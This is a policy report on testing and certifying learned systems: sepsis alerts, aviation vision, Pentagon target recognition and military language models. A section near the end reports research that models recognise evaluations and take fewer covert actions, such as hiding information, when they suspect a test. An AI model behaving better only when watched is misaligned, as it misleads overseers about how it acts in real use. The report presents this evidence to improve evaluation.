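Patients, treatments and laboratory equipment change, so a sepsis model needs retraining periodically. If every new version needed a new application, manufacturers might leave old models in use for too long. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application.

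FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for a sepsis alert might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model once a year on each hospital's own records, keeping the same inputs, patients and purpose |
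| Retraining data | The latest 12 months of admissions, with doctors checking a random sample of the sepsis labels |
| Test | Run the new version silently on the next patients admitted, counting only scores from before treatment |
| Pass mark | Catches at least 60 percent of cases, and at least 20 percent of alerts are right. Otherwise the hospital keeps the old version |
| Impact | The new version might do better overall but worse for cancer patients, so the manufacturer reports their results separately |

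With such a plan, the regulator approves a test before the model to be tested exists, so the test has to be good. Retrained versions can get the same score and still behave differently, as the copies trained by D'Amour and colleagues did. That is a reason to check cancer patients separately. The test also has to be large enough. Estimating the 60 percent to within 5 points takes about 370 sepsis cases, or some 11,000 encounters at the average rate in Wong's study. Emory had five times as many encounters in two months, but the hospital with 50 cases a year would need more than seven years.

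Retraining data need as much care as the test, because successful alerts can make the data misleading. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of symptoms, and 60 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Alerts prompt doctors to treat 40 of these 60 early enough to prevent it. The records now show 20 cases in 100, so a model trained on them will underestimate the danger of the pattern. If it then stops issuing alerts for such patients, more of them will develop sepsis. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by recording which patients were treated because of an alert and handling them separately in training.

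Bayesian Health's device has no authorised plan, according to the FDA (2026) record. The company must decide whether each change needs a new submission, and must document every change either way.

### No learning in flight

EASA is stricter about systems that change in service. Its November 2025 proposal excludes "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems", as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA describes this boundary as deliberate and expects low-risk applications to advance faster. The proposal also leaves room for what the agency calls "controlled experimentation", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

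The FDA and the FAA are more alike than they seem. Under the invented plan above, the sepsis model would stay frozen between yearly updates, and each new version would have to pass a test before clinicians relied on it. In the FAA's terms, it would be a series of learned systems rather than a learning system. Daedalean can likewise retrain PilotEye's network on the ground. The FDA adds permission to release the next version without asking again, provided it passes the agreed test.

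That permission is easier to justify in a hospital. A large health system can collect thousands of new cases in a year, compare the old and new versions on the same patients, and go back to the old one the same day if the new one does badly. A PilotEye that kept learning in flight would have little to learn from, since the pilot can correct a false alarm but usually can't report an aircraft that nobody saw. Each aeroplane would also gradually develop its own version of the network, which regulators would not have tested.

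## Target recognition and the Pentagon's testing rules

Armed forces use target-recognition models to find tanks, missile launchers and other equipment in drone and satellite images. An army often can't check afterwards whether a model was right, so it depends on tests before use more than a hospital does. Few results are public, and the two best known are poor.

### Right 25 percent of the time, confident 90 percent

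In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental targeting model. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model did well when the sensor data showed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the model was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90 percent.

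Simpson blamed the training data. The test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it can't show which change caused the failure. Air Force Times later wrote that the model scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment, not a model in service.

How can a model be so sure and so wrong? A typical classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into percentages. With two labels, the formula is

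confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the gap between the two scores. If "missile" scores 3.2 and "no missile" scores 1.0, d is 2.2 and the confidence is 90 percent. Training adjusts the scores only on the training images. An image from an unfamiliar angle can produce the same gap, even though the network has learned nothing about that angle. The percentage is a success rate only if someone has compared it with results in the same conditions.

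That comparison requires only black-box access and very few images. If the model were really right 90 percent of the time, it would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of getting five or fewer of 20 independent images right. Twenty images from the second sensor would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include them.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. A week after its first trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Maven was less accurate in Ukraine. York (2024), in *NYT*, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify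 targets* gives the same 84 and 60 percent, but for "objects" rather than tanks.

Neither account gives the number of images or the number of false alarms. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and the model mistakes 1 percent of the others for tanks:

| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, out of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Other vehicles reported as tanks | 99 | 99 |
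| Share of reports that are right | 38% | 23% |

A model's recall is the share of actual tanks it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported tanks that are actually tanks. Maven's published figures appear to be recall. A commander deciding whether to fire also needs to know the precision, which depends on how many harmless vehicles are in the area.

Newer accounts describe problems without giving percentages. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, recalls that the early models were not adapted to snow or tanks. American teams gathered new images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. Manson also reports that target recognition has not succeeded on autonomous drones. Models trained on images of Chinese ships recognised a Chinese destroyer only some of the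 time. The 2024 figures are probably out of date after so much retraining, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Images that the buyer does not control

An air force cannot readily collect more images of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles, as a driverless-car company can by filming more pedestrians. It may have huge amounts of drone and satellite imagery from overhead but hardly any from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones, but if they have never photographed a launcher in snow, they have to guess what it looks like.

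Opponents can also hide their equipment under nets or among trees, or put out decoys, and combat damage changes how equipment looks. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

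Accurate labels are hard to get. If analysts who are right 84 percent of the time label a test set, a perfect model will appear to be wrong on 16 percent of the images. Labellers with more time and several views of the same vehicle should do better. The most reliable labels come from filming vehicles on a military range, where the testers know what each one is, but they can only film equipment that the army has captured, bought or copied.

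Contractors do much of the labelling. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages development of Maven's vision models, planned a labelling contract that could be worth $700 million or more, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reports that NGA also increasingly buys finished data and analysis from companies instead of developing its own systems. Manson describes drone companies that preferred their own algorithms to Maven's.

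Data rights matter here because a government that pays for a finished model does not automatically receive the training images, or permission to show them to an independent tester. The contract has to include both. If the government asks for them after awarding it, it may have to pay whatever the contractor wants.

### Whether the weapons directive applies

A hypothetical model finds mobile missile launchers in drone video. In one version, it draws a box around each launcher for an analyst to check. In another, the same network runs on a small munition that can attack what it finds without human approval.

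The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapons, applies first. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The munition meets that definition, so senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service, unless an exception applies. They need evidence that it works in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts.

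According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must also have adequate training and doctrine to understand what the system can and cannot do. Its controls and displays must be "readily understandable" to trained operators. A readable display could still be dangerous if it showed 90 percent confidence for a model that is right a quarter of the time.

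There is little public evidence that the senior review has been used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived the requirement. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

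The analyst's version uses the same weights and can lead to the same strike, but on the usual reading it needs no senior review because it is not itself a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. Otherwise, the review can miss the system that makes the decision.

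The analyst's check is a safeguard only if there is time for it. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, a new target arrives every 17 seconds. With 50 people on duty at all times, each would have about 14 minutes per target. With five, each would have less than a minute and a half. An approval that relies on human review should therefore state the number of reviewers.

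### Who sees which images

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out detailed duties for testing the model. It focuses on models trained from labelled examples, such as this one. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it would not cover a language model or the agents that flew the F-16.

The work should begin before anyone signs a contract. The manual tells the testers to help the programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, write terms for access to:

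- the training and validation images
- the model's design and weights
- the training settings
- the developer's computing environment

The programme manager must also make sure the testers get the data and the associated rights. This is easier while several companies are still competing for the contract.

The manual then divides the images into four sets. The contents below are invented:

| Set | Contents | Who has access | Purpose |
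|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,000 real and 8,000 synthetic images | Developer and testers | Fitting the weights |
| Validation | 1,000 images from the same sources | Developer and testers | Adjusting the training settings |
| Test | 1,000 images from the same sources | Developer and testers | Checking the finished model on images that both sides know |
| Independent test | 500 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles filmed on military ranges | Testers and a trusted agent, never the developer | Judging performance in realistic conditions |

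The trusted agent helps the testers build and maintain the test sets. For PilotEye, the developer set aside the test images and regulators audited the records. The Pentagon's manual goes further by requiring a test set that the developer never receives, which protects the result even if the developer's records are wrong.

The rule that the independent set must have "no common instance" with the others still allows leakage, because neighbouring video frames, or photographs of the same truck on different days, arguably count as separate instances. The testers should therefore keep every vehicle and flight in the independent set out of training.

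Synthetic images create a related problem, because the manual allows them in the independent set too. If the same program generated the training and test images, and it renders snow badly, the model can pass by recognising badly rendered snow. The manual requires test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and an assessor should ask for separate scores on each.

### Testing the invented model

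In developmental testing, the first stage, contractors and government engineers look for faults while the design can still change. In 2025, the Pentagon's research and engineering office issued advisory guidebooks on developmental testing for AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, notes that the Pentagon's test guidance is generally not binding, unlike its policies. At this stage, the contractor might compare several versions of the launcher model on the shared test set and keep the one that finds 94 percent of the launchers.

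Operational testing follows, in conditions close to real use. A military test agency runs the model on the independent set:

| Condition | Launchers | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Under nets | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Snow | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 355 | 71% |

With only 100 launchers in snow, the 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but it is clearly far below 94 percent. The testers needed only black-box access to get this result, though access to the training data helps them explain it. If they count the training images and find none with snow, they can ask for snow images instead of leaving the developer to try new network designs.

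The overall 71 percent means less here than it would for a system that faces no opponent. An opponent who suspects that nets work can put every launcher under one, and the model will then find 60 percent at best. If the war continues into winter, the model will do worse. A certifier should set a minimum for each condition that an opponent could choose or wait for.

Suppose the contractor asks for the images of the 60 launchers the model missed in snow. If the testers hand them over, they have to film new images for the next independent test. Under the manual, the independent set is also expected to grow over time, so someone has to keep paying for range time, vehicles and film crews after the first test.

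The retrained model also has to repeat the parts of the test that it passed before. The manual tells testers to consider that the same training data can produce different models in different runs, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Retraining that improves results in snow could also worsen results under nets. A computer can process 2,500 images in minutes, so an army that retrains a model overnight, as the Maven teams did, can still test it in the morning if the images are ready.

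Engineers may have to compress the network to fit the munition's smaller computer. The manual requires testers to consider the effect of compression and to evaluate the model as part of the complete system, but says only that they "may" test the model on its own. That priority makes sense for the final decision, but a team that skips the model test will find it harder to work out why the complete system failed.

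Live-fire testers, who study how weapons survive attack and how well they destroy targets, must also try to deceive the model or tamper with its data. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would prevent foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". For the launcher model, a tester could paint a pattern on a friendly truck to make the model classify it as a launcher. Tests like this are much less likely to reveal behaviour that a dishonest trainer has hidden in the model.

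War can also expose errors outside the model. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike to ageing target databases rather than a misread image. The launcher model could pass every test above and still contribute to a similar mistake if another part of the system supplied an old description of the building next door.

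### The people who run the tests

The manual requires the test team to include experts in AI, learning models and the related data, but it does not say how many. These experts have to notice leakage between data sets and check whether a model's confidence matches its results. The team also needs people who know the equipment. A former launcher crew member could suggest hiding places that a machine-learning specialist might not think of, and an experienced imagery analyst could spot a mislabelled decoy.

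The manual also requires testers to assess whether operators can predict the system's behaviour and notice when it goes wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official, Cropsey, said that in narrow uses people can still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. For example, an analyst who knows that launchers keep to roads will question a result that puts one in the middle of a lake. This check is weaker when the software combines many sources. Maven now has 179 data feeds, and few analysts could trace a result through all of them.

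### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that the law does not require or that others already do. The office had issued the AI manual five months earlier. By law, it must still approve the operational test plans of every major weapons programme, but it now has fewer people to read them, even as the plans require more knowledge of data and machine learning.

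In a second memorandum, in November 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements as part of a wider effort to field weapons faster. GAO published its report the following month but had finished the draft before the memorandum, so it did not assess the change.

GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully reflect four practices of leading companies:

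- involving testers early
- testing in repeated short cycles
- using digital models of the product
- getting regular feedback from users

The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked them. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The report is about weapons in general, but involving testers early matters even more for a learned system, because a tester who joins after the contract is signed may find that nobody bought access to the training images.

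Pressure to adopt AI quickly grew in 2026. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget process. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that in June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum of 5 June required Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The requirements described above are from the 2023 version.

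NGA has offered companies a quicker route to acceptance. In 2024 it began a trial scheme to accredit vision models. NGA (2024) described the scheme as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its model. By May 2026 it was inviting companies into a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could help a company win contracts and save each buyer from repeating the same checks, but a buyer who plans to use a model in snow would still need to test it in those conditions.

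On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, intended to deal with a purchasing system that does not keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memorandum of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the main dates for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and asking Congress for purchasing powers. None concerns testing. If the command gets its own power to buy weapons, someone will have to decide whether its testers answer to the same commander who wants the weapons quickly.

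### Speed and independence

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. The CSIS paper says that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from an American technology policy group, says that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than Cold War analysts processed in a year, so refusing to automate means leaving most of it unexamined. On this view, the technology is ready but institutions have not caught up. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force similarly complained of "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

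In June 2025, GAO found that major Pentagon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. A vision model could go through hundreds of versions in that time.

Supporters of strong independent testing worry about mistakes that speed makes harder to notice. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) that positive identification determines "whether you're going to be correct" and whether the country will later owe an apology. Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable to judge whether the military is moving too fast. GAO, which calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", adds that testers often get blamed for delays caused by unrealistic plans.

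The two sides disagree less about testing than about who should control it and when it should happen. The CSIS paper calls for mature evaluation built around AI and proposes learning through exercises that American forces control. Such exercises would produce good evidence because their organisers know what every vehicle is. Learning from combat is less reliable, partly because crews rarely find out about launchers the model missed.

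Independent testing can also be fast. Collecting images and negotiating data rights take months, but an agency can do both before the model exists. After that, testing a new version takes hours. A permanent team with a good collection of secret images would let the Pentagon replace models faster and with less risk. Cutting that team would save little time on each version and make it harder to know whether the new one is better.

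The case for speed is stronger when soldiers are already dying for lack of a tool. Maven's early users in Ukraine had a poor model, but a commander could reasonably have preferred it to nothing, as long as analysts checked each result and knew it was less reliable in snow. An urgent approval should list that weakness, limit the model to advising people, and expire unless someone tests the model properly.

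### Britain and Europe

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, a month before the Pentagon's manual. JSP 936 covers responsibility and risk throughout a system's life, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers accountable for their use of AI. The Pentagon's manual is more specific about which images a developer may see.

British forces also rely on safety cases for military equipment. A safety case for the launcher model might include the claim that "analysts will reject most false reports", which an assessor could challenge without knowing how the network works. But as the Nimrod's safety case showed, a written argument is no help if everyone involved already believes the conclusion. American testers are given images that the developer has never had, which makes poor results harder to ignore. The two approaches would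 work well together, with the independent test as evidence in the safety case.

Other European forces could start from civil aviation rules. Europe's common military airworthiness requirements already follow EASA's rules closely, although EASA does not regulate military aircraft and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. EASA's learning assurance would also suit much of the launcher model's development. The American manual has a similar sequence of data management, training and checks on the converted model, and both use the term "inference model verification".

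The civil method would need changes to deal with an enemy. PilotEye's developers can describe the aircraft and weather it will meet, and civil aircraft do not disguise themselves to defeat it. An enemy can disguise its launchers, so the launcher model's operating domain could be out of date within weeks. Civilian auditors may also lack clearance to see the images, so a defence ministry would need its own auditors.

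The civil severity scale would be harder to adapt. A failure that could kill two or more people calls for software Level A, where EASA will not at first accept learned systems. A force that applied the same scale to people on the ground could not approve the munition. It might approve the analyst's version at a lower level if it could show that analysts catch nearly all of the model's dangerous mistakes while working at wartime speed.

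## Language models bought for military use, and ways to prove what they were trained on

The Pentagon's AI testing manual does not cover language models, but since December 2025 the US military has given general-purpose ones to more than a million people, and it has used one of them in a war. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developer trains it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and nobody has fully catalogued those words.

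### From office work to Maven

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It passed a million users within two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join the site. ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok went live on 31 August. By then the site had 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

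This part of the work is unclassified. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil. For Grok, it mentions supply-chain management and market research by purchasing staff.

Language models are also used on the classified networks that support combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in its operations against Iran. Nobody outside the military knows how much Claude helped to choose targets, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star.

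In late February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the designation in August, though a second case was still open in September.

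In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), to put their AI on classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). It was unclear how the military would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven's users had tried ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

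### Security checks and favourite models

ChatGPT Mil went live "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Both it and Grok are cleared at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance concerns how safely a service stores and processes data, so a cleared model could still invent a regulation or misstate how much fuel a convoy needs.

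The best-documented comparison of the models themselves began in March 2026, when the Pentagon asked 25 "power users", heavy users of its AI tools in five military commands, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that the models responded differently to the same prompts, but declined to give measurements or rankings.

Twenty-five people are enough to find out whether a tool is awkward to use, but not to choose between two similar ones. If each person picked the model they preferred out of two, at least 18 would have to pick the same one before chance became an unlikely explanation. Users may also prefer a fluent model to an accurate one, especially if they don't know the right answer.

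In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details about testing or safeguards. She noted that the only evidence of success it had cited was how much the models were used, and asked how it compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models on a particular task. Outsiders have no evidence that anyone measured how often these models were wrong before the military started using them. The Pentagon may have good tests that it keeps secret, since published results could help an enemy find a model's weaknesses.

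*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. In November, after President Trump ordered a rebrand of the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged the office to publish more about its work, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

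### The evaluation harness

On 11 March 2026, three months after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on any model and scores the answers. Companies had 13 days to respond to the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, 2026).

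The agencies wanted two products. One was a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, based on government work at every level of secrecy. Bidders had to explain how they would break a job into tasks, write the questions, set the scoring rules, and stop suppliers from gaming the tests. The other was the harness itself, which had to:

- run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection
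- test new models automatically as they arrive
- simulate a poor or broken network connection
- send hostile prompts to find weaknesses
- compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI

The last comparison is especially useful because most military users will work with a model rather than give it the whole job. Suppose analysts alone judge 80 of 100 intelligence reports correctly and a model alone judges 85. Together they might get 90 right if the analysts catch the model's mistakes, or only 82 if they accept its confident errors and overrule some of its good answers. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the requirement to find out whether such teams beat "either humans or AI alone".

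This is a sensible design, and a buyer could carry it out with black-box access. The request shows what officials wanted to measure in March, but we can't tell from it what they had measured before deploying Gemini to a million users.

### What the buyer receives

The military's contracts with these companies are not public, but the usual terms for commercial models are well known:

| Item | Does the buyer get it? | What the buyer can check with it |
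|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Yes | Its answers to questions the buyer chooses |
| System card, the developer's report on its own tests and the model's risks | Usually | Which problems the developer looked for and found |
| Weights | Sometimes, mainly for models that anyone can download | Whether the model has changed, and some of its internal computation |
| Training data and records | Almost never | Whether test questions leaked into training, and what material is missing or false |

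The known terms for ChatGPT Mil cover what soldiers type into it, not the data used to build the model. The service keeps what they type inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on it.

Full data access would help less than it did for PilotEye, because language models are trained on far more data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read them all. Auditors could still search the data by computer or read a random sample. A buyer who insists on full access can choose a model with public training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, but would probably have to accept a less capable one.

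### Questions the model has seen before

A buyer who cannot see the training data cannot easily tell whether a model worked out the answers to a test or had already trained on them. Engineers call training on test answers contamination, and it inflates a model's score just as leaked test images would inflate PilotEye's. A model that can answer 60 percent of new questions would score 72 percent if it had memorised the answers to 30 percent of the test. It would then win the contract over a better model that scored 68 percent without having trained on any of the answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people post, discuss and translate popular test questions on the web, and developers collect those pages as training data.

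Researchers at Scale AI measured the effect of contamination in 2024 by writing about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match those in a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination is a serious reason to distrust small differences in public scores, but it doesn't mean good models are only repeating memorized answers.

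A buyer testing a model from outside may fail to detect contamination. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, tried a standard method, which assumes that a model finds text from its training data more predictable than other text. They took a model with about 4 billion parameters and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on about 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The method wrongly indicated that the model had not been trained on them. Its score, which should be lower for training data, was higher for the real conversations than for ones that ChatGPT had made up. Rewording the conversations before training widened the gap, to 0.411 for the real conversations against 0.115 for the made-up ones. The team attributes this to the made-up conversations being simpler, and so easier to predict whether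 or not the model has seen them.

Huang and colleagues developed a better method, which samples text from a model and compares the text's meaning and vocabulary with the suspected data. It worked on medical and legal models even when the trainer tried to hide the source. But it detects the influence of a whole dataset on a specialised model, and would probably miss 200 test questions among trillions of words of training data.

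The simpler remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation service that grades models on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the tester must also stop the supplier from keeping the questions. A military tester can avoid this problem by running the model on a government network.

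### Models that recognise a test

A second problem, which secret questions do not solve, is that recent models show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated, and may behave better when they do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and conversation records into tests and real use. On AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is chance, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

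A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers altered the reasoning to remove that awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of test cases. It reports missing evidence honestly in 99 percent of the cases it recognises and in 90 percent of the others. The test score is

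0.80 × 99 + 0.20 × 90 = 97.2 percent

In real use, the model is honest 90 percent of the time if it never misclassifies the work as a test. Its 10 percent failure rate is more than three times the rate the test suggested.

White-box access helps a buyer check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the buyer can alter the model's internal activity, which black-box access does not allow. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity that accompanied test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose in some tests.

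Pentagon staff have typed tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil, which gives the department an unusual source of test material. Testers could take a random sample, remove personal details, and run the prompts on a new model before release. The prompts come from real work, and suppliers who keep their promise not to train on them will not have seen the answers. Officers who know the subject would have to mark the replies, which is slow but requires no knowledge of neural networks. The test would still miss rare situations, including most of those that would arise in a future war.

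### Public summaries under European law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers that release general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use a European Commission form to state the kinds of data and the approximate amount, name the large public datasets, and describe the data they licensed, scraped, collected from users or generated with other models. For scraped data, they must list the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

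Writing the summary takes little work compared with training the model, and the rule covers the largest models sold in Europe. Of the three substitutes for data access, only the summary already works for models of that size. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The summary is too coarse for most of a certifier's questions. One size category for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer that scraped a million domains would list only 100,000 of them. If the list includes a large code-sharing site, the buyer still can't tell whether the developer copied the page with the test answers.

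A dishonest developer could also leave out a source or describe it vaguely. Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million discourage this, but someone has to discover the omission first. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, so a public summary of a commercial model may not cover extra data a company used to adapt the model for an army.

### Re-running part of the training

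A buyer can't check a model simply by repeating the training and comparing the results. Repeating it is expensive, and two runs of the same training with different seeds end with different weights, as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers did. But a buyer can check a short stretch of one run. If the trainer records the weights at the start of the stretch and the exact order of the examples, anyone with the same data can repeat the next few steps and get almost the same result, with small differences from rounding.

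Researchers call this approach proof-of-learning. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent version:

1. The trainer publishes a plan that states the data, the network's design and the training settings.
2. During training, the trainer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, along with the order of the examples.
3. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
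4. A random draw then picks some segments. The trainer could not have predicted which ones.
5. The verifier re-runs those segments and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

If the trainer invented a share s of the segments, and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one invented segment is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Share of segments invented | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
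|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule of three applies here too. Checking a sample of training segments catches a trainer who skipped much of the work, but is much less likely to find a small change. If someone tampered with the weights in one of 10,000 segments, 299 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, using 2,700 honest and dishonest training runs. It wrongly rejected at most 4.4 percent of the honest ones. Each spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole process required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model and compares its statistics with the trainer's. Comparing statistics could not expose invented runs that copied figures from genuine training, and most of the system's accuracy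 came from the spot-checks.

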